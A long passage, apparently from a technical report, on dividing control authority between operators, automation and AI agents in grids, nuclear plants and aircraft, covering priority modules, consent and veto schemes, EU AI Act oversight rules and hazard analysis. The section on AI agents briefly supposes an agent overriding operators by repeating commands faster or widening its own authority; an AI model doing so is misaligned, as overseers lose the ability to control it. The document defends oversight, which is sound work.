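T, in minutes, sets how quickly the correction pulls the controller's command toward the valve's actual opening. Suppose the operator holds the valve at 40 per cent and the level at 50, and T is one minute. The error adds 5 points a minute to the command, so the command settles 5 points above the actual opening. When the operator lets go, the valve moves from 40 to 45 per cent instead of opening fully.

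Both methods depend on an accurate reading of the valve's position. If the position sensor is stuck at 70 per cent while the valve is at 30, a bumpless transfer will move the valve to 70. Anti-windup also makes a conflict harder to detect, because the gap between the two commands stays at 5 points instead of growing. An alarm based on how long the operator has been overriding the controller would still detect the conflict.

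### Switches and console locks

When a local/remote switch gives sole control of a pump to the buttons beside it, designers also have to decide what the protection system can still do. An automatic stop is usually worth keeping, but an automatic start could injure a technician working on the pump.

The Westinghouse module has a switch that lets through commands from both automatic systems, only one of them, or neither. The "neither" position turns off the module's outputs for maintenance. If someone forgets to turn the switch back, all commands stay blocked, including the protection system's, so the control room needs an alarm for that position.

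Where several consoles can command the same device, a lock can give one console control while the others only display the device's state. If that console must release the lock before another can take it, a broken or unattended console can keep everybody else out. If another console can seize the lock, the operator who had control may lose it without noticing, as happened on the John S. McCain. One compromise is to let another console request control, give the current operator a few seconds to refuse, and show on every screen which console has control. An emergency stop should work from any console, regardless of which one holds the lock.

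The NRC guidance calls for a switch that disables the workstations in the main control room when operators abandon it, because a fire or flood there could generate false commands. A short circuit caused by the fire must not be able to re-enable the workstations. The Westinghouse module disables remote manual control only after both automatic systems send a signal, so a single fault cannot lock the operators out.

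### Adding commands together on Airbus sidesticks

On Airbus airliners with sidesticks, the computers normally add the two pilots' inputs together rather than choosing between them, up to the most that one stick could command. Pilots can therefore double a correction by both making it, as when each pushes halfway forward and the aircraft gets a full nose-down command. They can also cancel each other's corrections, as when one pushes halfway forward and the other pulls halfway back.

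The sticks do not move together, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Lights and a spoken "dual input" warn them when both are using their sticks. A pilot can take sole control by holding down a button on the stick. If both pilots press their buttons, the last to press gets control.

The priority button on an Airbus sidestick lets either pilot take control instantly, but it doesn't settle a disagreement between them. About three minutes before Air France Flight 447 hit the Atlantic in 2009, the pilot in the left seat pressed the button to take priority. The pilot in the right seat took it back almost immediately without announcing it. When neither pilot has priority, the aircraft adds their stick inputs together. Adding an operator's adjustment to a controller's command in a plant works in much the same way, and windup is one of the results.

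### Hard limits or operator override?

A priority rule does not check whether the highest-ranking command is right. If a faulty sensor produces that command, the equipment will still carry it out, as the 737 MAX did. One remedy is to compare several sensors before any command reaches the priority module. In the larger designs that Müller and colleagues studied, the safety system acted only when at least two of its four subsystems signaled that action was needed, so one false reading could neither trigger nor stop it. This does not help if the same fault affects all the sensors.

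Some errors will still get through, and designers have to decide whether an operator may overrule the automation. *Operator or Automation?*, an episode of the safety podcast DisasterCast, calls this the "Question of Final Authority". Should automation prevent every state that its designers consider dangerous, or should the operator be able to use any control at any time? One of the episode's examples is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. Its dose limit can be soft, so that a doctor may override it, or hard, so that nobody can.

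Supporters of hard limits can point to Three Mile Island, where operators cancelled a correct action because they had misread the situation. Stress and pressure to keep producing do not affect a limit set in advance, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Supporters of override can reply that designers do not foresee everything. A railway interlocking might stop a train from leaving a dangerous place, and a warship in combat may need a "battle short" to run its engines beyond their temperature limits.

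Much of the disagreement depends on how harmful a false action is. In a hypothetical example, equipment takes 100 automatic actions, 90 correct and 10 false. Operators who can override them cancel 8 of the false ones but also 1 of the correct ones, which leads to an accident. If a false action only loses a day's production, the override saves eight days' production but causes one accident. If a false action is as bad as an accident, the override prevents eight accidents and causes one. This is why a limit that operators cannot override can suit a chemical plant that can shut down safely but be wrong for an aircraft whose automation can push it into a dive.

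When one action is clearly safer than its opposite, operators can have more authority to take it than to reverse it. Any operator may trip the plant at any time, but cancelling a trip is harder. Extra steps are useful only if they add information. The NRC guidance requires two separate actions for each command from a workstation, but notes that this protects against stray commands, not operator error. An operator who has misdiagnosed the problem will confirm the wrong command. A second person's agreement or a reading from an independent gauge would be a better test.

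### When one of the sources is an AI agent

A priority module can treat an AI agent as one more source of commands. However complicated its reasoning, the agent can only send "open", "close" or nothing, so engineers can still test every combination of the module's inputs. They cannot test the agent this way, because even a learned controller with only eight sensors, each with 100 possible readings, has 10 quadrillion input combinations. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take more than 300 years.

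This is a good reason not to give an AI agent the highest rank. The NRC's December 2025 draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* also defines a predictable safety system as one in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A learned controller that no longer changes after training could meet this definition, but a language-model agent often could not, because language models commonly generate text with some randomness.

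The equipment must also distinguish the agent's commands from the operator's. An agent that uses an operator's login or console has the operator's rank, much as Amazon's coding tool had its engineer's permissions. The agent therefore needs its own input or identity, ranked below the operator's. An operator's override should stay in force until a person releases it. If the latest command always took priority, the agent could undo the override, because software can repeat a command faster than any person.

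A low rank limits an agent only when its commands conflict with those from another source. For most of the day there may be no other commands, so the lowest-ranking source could control the valve nearly all the time. Each module also handles commands for only one device, so it cannot stop an agent from reaching the same result through another. Limits on the tank's level and on how fast the agent can change it apply even when there are no competing commands.

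## Dividing authority between an operator and an AI agent

A low rank does not restrain an AI agent when nobody else is sending commands, so somebody has to decide beforehand which actions it may take alone and which need an operator's agreement. There are five main arrangements: the agent may only advise, act after the operator consents, act unless the operator vetoes it in time, act and then report, or act freely within fixed limits.

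Suppose the voltage in one part of a grid is 412 kV and rising by 1 kV a minute, so it will reach its 420 kV limit in eight minutes. An agent has just worked out that connecting a shunt reactor would bring the voltage down. The operator needs about four minutes to act on a message from the agent: one to notice it, two to check it and one to switch the reactor by hand.

### The agent advises

If the agent can only advise, the operator connects the reactor four minutes after the message, with four minutes to spare. To judge the advice, the operator has to see the readings behind it, how old they are, and which side effects the agent has calculated. If the agent has checked the voltage but not the load on nearby lines, the screen should show that the load is unchecked.

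Advice fails when people follow a bad suggestion or reject a good one. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that ignored where storms were heading. Olson counts this as a loss of authority, because people cannot really overrule a recommendation too complex for them to assess.

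In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn had sixteen air traffic controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. The controllers later received advice on similar conflicts and believed it came from automation. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them more highly and responded to them faster.

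Operators may reject sound advice because it is unfamiliar. They would accept more advice from an agent that imitated them, but the agent would also reproduce their blind spots. The Spanish operators usually countered oscillations by connecting more lines, which raised the voltage. An agent that had learned from them would probably have recommended the same action, and they would probably have accepted it.

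### The agent acts after consent

If the agent does the switching but must first get the operator's consent, the reactor is in service after three minutes instead of four. Noticing and checking still take most of that time. The screen has to list everything the command will change, because the operator can only consent to what the screen shows.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots use the power to refuse what automation proposes. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents in which air traffic control sent clearances and the automation proposed how to carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict. Either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out in an unsuitable way. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They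 were particularly bad at noticing unsuitable execution, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

People tend to check that the expected change has happened, and seldom look for others. Olson gives the example of flight computers, some of which delete the altitude limits stored for an approach when the pilot selects a different landing runway. This makes sense if the new runway faces the other way, but not if it is parallel to the old one. Pilots often fail to notice the deletion. A grid operator who approves "connect Reactor 3" could similarly miss that the same command cancels an earlier instruction to a power station.

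Making operators more suspicious may not help them detect conflicts. In Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), pilots who trusted air traffic control highly were worse at detecting conflicts, but so were pilots who had little trust in the automation.

Olson and Sarter's *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who nevertheless strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent over automation that acts unless stopped, mainly because the first kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards the second arrangement, known as management by exception, when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Neither the survey nor the experiment shows which arrangement is safer, because the experiment tested only consent and the survey covered preferences and experiences.

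An operator's approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. Suppose an operator approves connecting a reactor at 14:00, but the agent has to wait for a breaker to become available. By 14:06 the voltage has fallen to 404 kV for other reasons, and connecting the reactor would push it too low. The approval should lapse after a set time, or as soon as the voltage leaves the range in which the operator gave it.

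### The agent acts unless the operator vetoes it

The advantage of a veto window over requiring consent is that the agent still acts if nobody answers. The window doesn't save time if the operator is to make an informed decision. An operator who needs one minute to notice a proposal and two to check it needs at least three minutes under either arrangement. A shorter window lets the agent act before the check is finished.

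A veto, where the agent acts unless the operator objects, is suitable when doing nothing is more dangerous than the proposed action and the action is easy to reverse. An operator who doesn't object may have checked the proposal and agreed, or may have been on the telephone, so the log should not record both cases as approval.

The screen needs to show the time left and what will happen if the operator cancels. If three proposals arrive together, each with a three-minute window, and the operator takes three minutes to check the first, the agent will carry out the other two unchecked. A "hold" button that stops the clocks without rejecting the proposals would help if the process itself can wait.

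### The agent acts and reports

If the voltage rises by 5 kV a minute instead of 1, it reaches the limit in 96 seconds. Advice, consent and a three-minute veto window would all be too slow, so the agent has to act first and report afterwards. The operator needs to see what the agent changed, why, and how to reverse it. This information should appear beside the equipment's symbol on the main display, so that an operator who was looking elsewhere when the agent acted can still see it.

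When no decision requires the operator to look at the process, the operator is more likely to have an outdated picture of it. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which software automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the aircraft's systems. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice that an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above the aircraft, and when the aircraft climbed, they responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

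Reversing an action can also be harder than expected. In another study that Olson cites, more than three quarters of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. An operator who has to rewrite an agent's instructions to undo one switching action has much less authority in practice than their formal role gives them.

### The agent acts freely within fixed limits

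Engineers can also let an agent act without the operator's approval within limits that other equipment enforces. For example, the agent may be allowed to switch reactors up to three times an hour to keep the voltage between 400 and 415 kV. The operator then watches how much of the allowance is left instead of deciding on each action.

Problems arise when the agent uses up its allowance without anyone noticing. It might switch three reactors in ten minutes and hold the voltage at 414 kV, which looks healthy, but have no means left to stop the next rise. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost an engine off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to apply increasing control force to keep the wings level, but the crew could not easily see this. When they disconnected it, they were unprepared for the force needed to fly level, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before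 they recovered.

A message after the second switching action would give the grid operator time to prepare. Even so, limits on the number of actions are only a rough safeguard, because the same three actions may be harmless in the morning and dangerous in the evening.

### When either side can take control

Some designs let the operator and the software take control from each other at any time. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) compares this with a design in which only the operator can switch a robot between manual driving and autonomous navigation.

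Their software compared the robot's speed towards its destination with the speed that an ideal planner would choose, and smoothed the difference so that brief stops did not count:

smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

An early version switched who was driving whenever the smoothed error passed 0.07 metres a second. At the largest possible error, 0.1 metres a second, it would take 20 readings to pass that threshold. This version still switched too often in a pilot test, so Chiou and colleagues added a rule to ignore large errors while the robot was reversing, since the driver was then probably trying to get out of a corner.

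In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like course. In the second, 12 people drove a real robot around a university building to find hazard signs and stuffed animals, which represented disaster victims.

| Average per run | Simulated robot, only operator switches | Simulated robot, both can switch | Real robot, only operator switches | Real robot, both can switch |
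|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 419 seconds | 374 seconds | 328 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Changes of control | 10.4 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Changes made by the software | None | 1.3 | None | 3.4 |
| Reported workload (higher is harder) | 44 | 33 | 26 | 30 |

Shared control seemed better in the simulator, but practice may explain part of the improvement, because the same people had driven the course with operator-only switching seven months earlier. With the real robot, the rise in changes of control was statistically significant, but the differences in time and workload between the two designs were not.

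Chiou and colleagues attribute this rise to a "conflict for control". Some operators left the planned route to read a hazard sign or struggled to get past a box in a doorway. The software detected poor progress and took over, and the operators took control back to finish what they were doing. On average, operators made about 11.7 changes themselves when the software could also make them, 2.6 more than when it could not. This is consistent with operators reversing most of the software's 3.4 changes, although averages are not enough to prove it.

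Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed the drivers down, or the software may have intervened more for drivers who were already slow. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

The drivers probably knew who had control, because an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice announced each change of control made by the software. The steering confusion on the USS John S. McCain differed in this respect. The software had no information about the driver's new goal. It could not switch control again for a couple of seconds after each change, but this did not prevent the conflict because the drivers' manoeuvres lasted longer.

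Chiou and colleagues suggest software that infers what the operator is trying to do, explains why it is proposing a switch, and negotiates handovers, which either side can refuse. Inferring intentions is difficult, and an agent that infers them wrongly will be just as intrusive. A control room could begin with a simpler rule that lets the agent take over unattended equipment, but not equipment that an operator is actively using. The agent would still provide a backup for an operator who is incapacitated or has lost contact with the robot, which Chiou and colleagues see as a benefit of shared control.

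### Why authority depends on the function and the plant's state

A single level of authority for the whole agent would be too high for some functions or too low for others. An operator can disconnect a wrongly connected reactor within minutes, but cannot undo a power cut to a hospital. Some actions must happen within a second, while others take an hour to plan. Sometimes only people on site know whether a line is safe to energise.

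The same action can also help in one state and do harm in another. Disconnecting customers helps a grid that is short of generation, but tends to make high voltage worse, as it did in the Iberian blackout. European grid operators already distinguish normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration states, and an agent's permissions could be set separately for each. For example, the agent might switch reactors without consent in the normal and emergency states, but need consent for every action during restoration, when its model of the grid may no longer match what is connected.

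An operator can declare which state applies, or fixed measurements can determine it. The agent should not decide this itself, because it could widen its own authority by mistake. If the readings are missing or contradictory, the agent should have only the permissions that are safe in every state.

Responsibility has to be divided the same way as authority, or operators end up in what Olson calls a "responsibility-authority double bind". An operator cannot fairly be held responsible for an action that protection equipment took in a fifth of a second, though the company can be held responsible for the equipment's settings.

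### An authority table for a grid control room

The table below is an invented example of how a grid company might write this down for the normal and alert states. Its limits and times are not recommendations.

| | Switching a reactor | Redispatching generation | Shedding load | Restoring supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may start** | Agent, up to three times an hour; operator at any time | Operator, including by approving the agent's proposal | Protection system; operator by hand | Operator, with a colleague's agreement |
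| **Who may stop** | Operator | Operator, by a new instruction to the power station | Operator, for manual orders only | Any operator or field crew |
| **Who prevails** | A safety lock for work on the equipment, then the voltage relay, then the operator, then the agent | Operator | Protection system, then the operator | Whoever says that it is unsafe |
| **Time limit** | Agent acts at once | Proposal lapses after 10 minutes | Protection acts in under a second; the agent's advice lapses after 2 minutes | Each step waits for consent |
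| **What is displayed** | Voltage before and after, and switchings left | Change at each station, lines relieved, effect on voltage | Customers affected, reason, effect on voltage | Live and dead equipment, crews at work, next step |
| **Fallback** | Voltage relay at the substation | Prepared list of instructions | Fixed shedding plan | Written restoration plan |
| **Who answers for the result** | Company for the agent's actions and limits; operator for overrides | Operator for the approval; company for the quality of the proposal | Company for protection settings; operator for manual orders | Shift supervisor |

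Filling in the cells raises questions that a phrase like "the operator has final authority" leaves open. The safety lock comes first because a relay that can overrule the operator and connect a reactor could injure a technician working on that reactor. The lock also stops the agent from connecting that reactor. The agent may connect another, but if none is left it has to call the operator immediately, because waiting for the voltage to reach its limit would leave too little time for a different remedy.

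An operator asked to approve a proposal has perhaps two minutes to check a redispatch that the agent calculated from thousands of readings. It would be unfair to hold the operator responsible for an error in those readings that the screen did not show. The table therefore divides responsibility between the operator, who decided with the information available, and the company, which chose the agent and the display.

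The company also needs versions of the permissions for the emergency, blackout and restoration states. If these differ greatly, operators may forget which one applies, creating a new kind of mode error. Keeping the differences few and always showing them on the main screen would probably be safer than tailoring the permissions perfectly to each state.

### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

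*Article 14* does not require a person to approve each action, though two people must confirm certain biometric identifications. Oversight only has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so any of the five arrangements could comply. The article also sets no time limit for an override to take effect. Stopping a grid agent safely may require handing over its task, because the voltage will keep changing after the software halts.

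These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A private grid company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14.

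Many control-room tools may fall outside the rules. According to McCann FitzGerald, infrastructure AI counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and the company using it is an officially designated critical entity. Under the 2026 regulation, systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, convenience or automation do not fulfil a safety function. A component can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

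The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples for electricity grids. It classes software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check or warns the control room of an impending outage. These examples differ only slightly, and none of them covers software that operates grid equipment. An agent that switches reactors could endanger people if it malfunctioned, so there is a strong case for classing it as high-risk, but a supplier could describe its purpose as optimisation.

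*Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the person and the AI. At level 1, AI supplies information or supports a person's decisions. At level 2A it also carries out actions under the person's full authority, and at 2B the two work together and share some of that authority. At level 3 the AI acts on its own, and a person can override it at 3A but not at 3B. The paper's guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

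US nuclear regulation comes closer to an authority table. The traditional rule requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls before anyone operates other equipment that affects a reactor's power. Under the NRC's new Part 53, applicants must show how their design divides safety functions among people, automation and features that work without either. This allows highly autonomous plants, but applicants must justify the division for each function.

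In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants and hold that people remain responsible for safety. The guidance is not binding, but it would rule out giving a language-model agent the authority to shed load, however well the agent performed in testing.

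### Does consent become a formality?

All these rules rely on people noticing when something is wrong, and critics argue that people stop noticing once an agent makes hundreds of proposals. An operator who has approved 199 good proposals will hardly read the 200th. Requiring approval then delays the action and makes the operator the one to blame if it goes wrong, but does little to improve safety.

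Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals in a shift, two of them wrong. Checking each for two minutes would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the operator can spare only 100 minutes, each proposal gets 30 seconds. If a 30-second look catches 20 per cent of errors and a two-minute check catches 80 per cent, an operator who looks briefly at every proposal catches 0.4 errors a shift on average and misses 1.6.

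One remedy is to let the agent handle 150 proposals within fixed limits and ask for consent on the other 50, which gives the operator two minutes for each of those. This helps only if the company can tell which proposals are riskier. If errors are spread evenly, the 50 contain half an error on average, and the operator still catches 0.4. If the 50 contain three quarters of the errors, the operator catches 1.2. The change also helps if errors in those 50 would do the most damage, even when they are no more common there.

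Olson and Sarter's results support the critics, since trained pilots often failed to refuse faulty actions even over only eight descents. Frequent requests for consent make this worse but are not the only cause. If a display hides half of what a command will do, consent can become a formality even when the operator gives it only once a day.

Removing the consent requirement would also have drawbacks. Handling each instruction seems to help people keep track of the process, as the pilots with automatically loaded clearances showed. A veto may also be worth keeping even if it is rarely used, because an operator sometimes knows that a proposal is wrong, for example when a field crew has just phoned.

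Operators may rarely refuse an agent's proposals because the agent is right nearly all the time, so a low refusal rate does not prove that they are approving blindly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a "refuse" button, but measuring how often operators press it when they should requires an experiment with deliberately faulty proposals, preferably in a simulator.

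The law may also place obligations on the wrong party. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. A supplier can warn operators about trusting the agent too much, but the grid company decides how many proposals reach each desk and how many people are on shift. The company could limit approvals per hour, based on how long a proper check takes. At that limit, the agent would have to postpone less urgent proposals or pass the work to a second operator.

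## Finding conflicts before a system is used

A company can complete an authority table and still overlook two permitted actions that are harmful only together. Engineers look for these combinations on paper, by computer search and in simulators, and each method finds problems that the others tend to miss.

### Hazard analysis for several controllers

Many hazard analyses start with the parts that might break, so they miss many accidents in which no major part fails. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) cites a Boeing count of 75 fatal accidents to commercial jets between 2003 and 2012, most of which involved no major component failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with commands instead and treats every person or machine that gives them as a controller.

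Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, sets out a four-step analysis. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could arise. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller may fail to give it when the process needs it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Engineers then write design requirements from the resulting scenarios.

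The standard method examines commands one at a time. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extend it to teams by listing combinations of commands. Suppose two pumps, A and B, supply cooling water, and either one is enough. An operator and an AI agent can each stop A, B, both or neither, which makes 16 combinations.

| | Agent stops neither | Agent stops A | Agent stops B | Agent stops both |
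|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator stops neither** | Cooling | Cooling | Cooling | No cooling |
| **Operator stops A** | Cooling | Cooling | No cooling | No cooling |
| **Operator stops B** | Cooling | No cooling | Cooling | No cooling |
| **Operator stops both** | No cooling | No cooling | No cooling | No cooling |

Nine combinations leave the plant without cooling. In seven of them, one party stops both pumps, which an analysis of that party alone would find. In the other two, the operator stops one pump, perhaps for maintenance, while the agent stops the other, perhaps to save energy. Each action would be safe alone. A careful analyst using the standard method could find these two combinations by asking what else might be happening when the operator stops a pump, but the method does not require this question.

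The order of actions can also cause a conflict. For one action by each controller, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight sequences of starts and stops. If the operator is switching from pump A to pump B and the agent stops A before the operator has started B, cooling is temporarily lost, although both had the same goal of running B.

The lists grow quickly. Three controllers with four actions each have 4,096 combinations even without considering timing, so Kopeikin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that groups similar cases and automates part of the search. A person still has to think of causes in the later steps. *FASR*, a paper on a tool for automating another part of STPA, describes most of the method as still manual, slow and prone to error.

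Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), developed the extension into a full method called STPA-Teaming. Analysts use it to look for gaps, where nobody acts, and for overlaps, faulty transfers and mismatches in authority. Kopeikin tried it on a plan for crewed and uncrewed aircraft to fly together and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but Kopeikin was testing his own method, and a second analysis of any system tends to find something new.

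Plain STPA had a fairer test in a 2022 study summarised by MIT. Two independent teams analysed the same real system, one with STPA and the other with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method. Neither team knew that the system had already had a costly incident. The STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the incident, and the HAZOP team missed them. However, the study covered only one system, and one of its co-authors, Thomas, helps to develop STPA.

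Thomas also adds a step for people, where analysts ask what false belief could lead someone to give an unsafe command. In one of his examples, a driver using automatic parking briefly grabs the steering wheel, which switches the system off. The driver then fails to steer because he thinks the system is still on. Analysts have to imagine these false beliefs themselves, so the analysis leaves out any they don't think of.

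### Searching for the moment when belief and machine part

A computer can search for an operator's false beliefs about a machine if engineers describe both the machine and the operator's idea of it as sets of states and rules. Rushby (2002) demonstrated this in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, using an incident from a NASA simulator study. The captain had set the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that height the autopilot began to level off automatically, and a tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate. The adjustment cancelled the levelling-off. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet to about 5,500.

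Rushby wrote a few rules for the autopilot's modes and added a plausible belief that once a pilot arms the levelling-off function, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height. A program called Murφ then tried the rules in every possible order and found a sequence in which the belief was false. This can happen when the pilot arms the function, the aircraft gets close to the chosen height, and the pilot then selects another climb mode.

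The same method works on a pump. An operator switches it to manual and holds it at 30 per cent speed because a filter downstream is nearly blocked. The pump trips on low inlet pressure. When the pressure recovers, the trip resets itself and the pump restarts in automatic, its default mode, without telling anyone. The rules are:

- When the pump is available, selecting manual or automatic changes both the mode and the operator's belief.
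- A trip stops the pump but changes neither the mode nor the belief.
- A reset makes the pump available and puts it in automatic, but leaves the belief as it was.

The program checks whether the mode and the belief always match. Two modes, two pump conditions and two beliefs make eight possible joint states. Starting from the first row below, the program applies every rule that fits, notes each new state, and repeats.

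| State | Actual mode | Pump | Operator believes | How the search reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic | Available | Automatic | Start |
| 2 | Manual | Available | Manual | Operator selects manual in state 1 |
| 3 | Automatic | Tripped | Automatic | Trip in state 1 |
| 4 | Manual | Tripped | Manual | Trip in state 2 |
| 5 | Automatic | Available | Manual | Reset in state 4 |

State 5 violates the condition, and the program prints the route to it: manual, trip, reset. After that sequence in the plant, the controller may run the pump at 80 per cent while the operator thinks it is at 30. The operator could then make a mode error by entering a command suited to a mode the pump is no longer in.

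If the reset instead restored the mode that was in force before the trip, the search would find only states 1 to 4 and no mismatch. A message about the change would not rule out the mismatch, because operators can miss messages. Engineers could add a rule that the belief changes with the mode, but the model should also include the case where the operator misses the message. With that case included, the search reaches state 5 again.

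Rushby favors the method because test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences, while a program can try them all in a simplified model. The model can be quite crude. For example, his rules allow the aircraft to reach a height before it gets near it. Including such impossible sequences can cause an occasional false alarm, but if the flaw is absent from all the sequences in the model, it is absent from the possible ones too.

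The method is harder to apply to larger systems. Ten such pumps have more than a billion possible combinations of states, and numerical readings add many more, so engineers replace exact readings such as "57 per cent" with broader categories such as "below the alarm". This removes details of numbers and timing that some conflicts depend on. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* found that model checking alone had difficulty analysing an incident involving an Airbus's automatic speed protection, so it added a simulation.

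The belief is also a guess. Rushby looked for plausible beliefs, for instance in training material, and did not try to describe any particular pilot's. He was trying to find flaws, and a search that finds none shows only that the machine behaves as the tested beliefs predict. His example demonstrates how the search works, but he chose an incident that was already known, and he wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the real autopilot.

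### Conflicts as blocked transitions

In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais model what each party has the right to do, which avoids guessing at beliefs. They use Petri nets, diagrams in which circles stand for conditions and hold a token when the condition is true. A transition, such as a mode change, can fire only when all the circles leading into it hold tokens, and firing moves the tokens to the circles that follow. The analyst enters each party's possible actions and the conditions for them, then looks for a transition that can no longer fire.

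One of the two cases happened by accident in July 2011, during a test of an uncrewed helicopter called Ressac. The helicopter was flying itself to its first waypoint when rain began, and the safety pilot took manual control. While trying to land, he happened to fly over the waypoint, and the software recorded the first leg as complete. The ground crew's procedure did not advance, because it could do so only while the autopilot was flying. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed control back, Ressac headed for the second waypoint. The team had expected it to resume the first leg, and began to panic. About a dozen people besides the pilots were present, and nobody on the test team understood what the helicopter was doing.

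In the net, the helicopter's side has moved to the second leg, but the crew's side is stuck on the first because the event that would have moved it has already passed. Pizziol and colleagues call the cause a hidden transition, a change that one party can make without the other seeing it. The pump's silent reset is another example. They propose either removing the party's right to make the change alone or informing the other party. If the other party is a person, Pizziol and colleagues mark the result of informing them as uncertain, for the same reason that a message did not fix the problem with the pump.

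Conflicts can also come from the rules of authority themselves. Tessier and Dehais describe three levels of authority over a piece of equipment. A party with access can use the equipment when nobody else is using it. A party with pre-emption can take it from the other party, and a party with a control guarantee can keep the other from taking it back. If both have only access, each must wait for the other to let go. If both have pre-emption, they can keep taking control from each other indefinitely, as the drivers and the robot with the low battery did.

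A search for blocked transitions would not find that second pattern, because the transitions keep firing. Analysts have to check separately whether both parties hold pre-emption over the same equipment. The search can also miss a hidden transition in a more complete net. The pump's operator can always press "manual" again, so a net that includes this action has no permanent block, even though the operator sees no reason to do so. Pizziol and colleagues built both nets after the event and included only the relevant modes, which are much harder to identify before anything has gone wrong.

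### Trials with real crews

People do things that a model's rules don't cover, so designers also observe them in a simulator. The usual final check before a new nuclear control room goes into service is integrated system validation. Operating crews work through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents on a full-scale simulator, with the finished displays and procedures and the planned number of staff. Observers record whether the crew keeps the plant within its limits, how long the required actions take and what errors occur. They also measure workload and how well the crew understands the situation. The designers should set the pass criteria beforehand, because criteria chosen afterwards can make almost any result look acceptable.

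Such trials usually have only a handful of crews, because licensed operators are scarce and a plant needs most of them at work. Suppose a flaw would catch out one crew in ten. In a trial with six crews, there is a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) that none of them would encounter it. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the flaw at least once would require 29 crews. Small trials therefore usually reveal problems that affect most crews but often miss those that affect only a few.

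The choice of scenarios also limits what tests with crews can find. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737 that crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009. One of its two radio altimeters had failed. The crew knew this but did not realise that the automatic throttle was using the false height. The display used the same label for what the throttle was doing and what they expected it to do. The first officer was also still in training. A test scenario with only the failed altimeter might have gone smoothly. Feary and Roth want analysts to search for such combinations instead of screening out unlikely events early. Twenty possible complications make 1,140 combinations of three, and six crews running ten scenarios each could test at most 60 of them.

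Researchers can recruit far more people if they accept less experienced ones. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults in four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had less important alarms filtered out, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had an AI decision-support system. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI, though only in a control room that already has filtered alarms and on-screen procedures.

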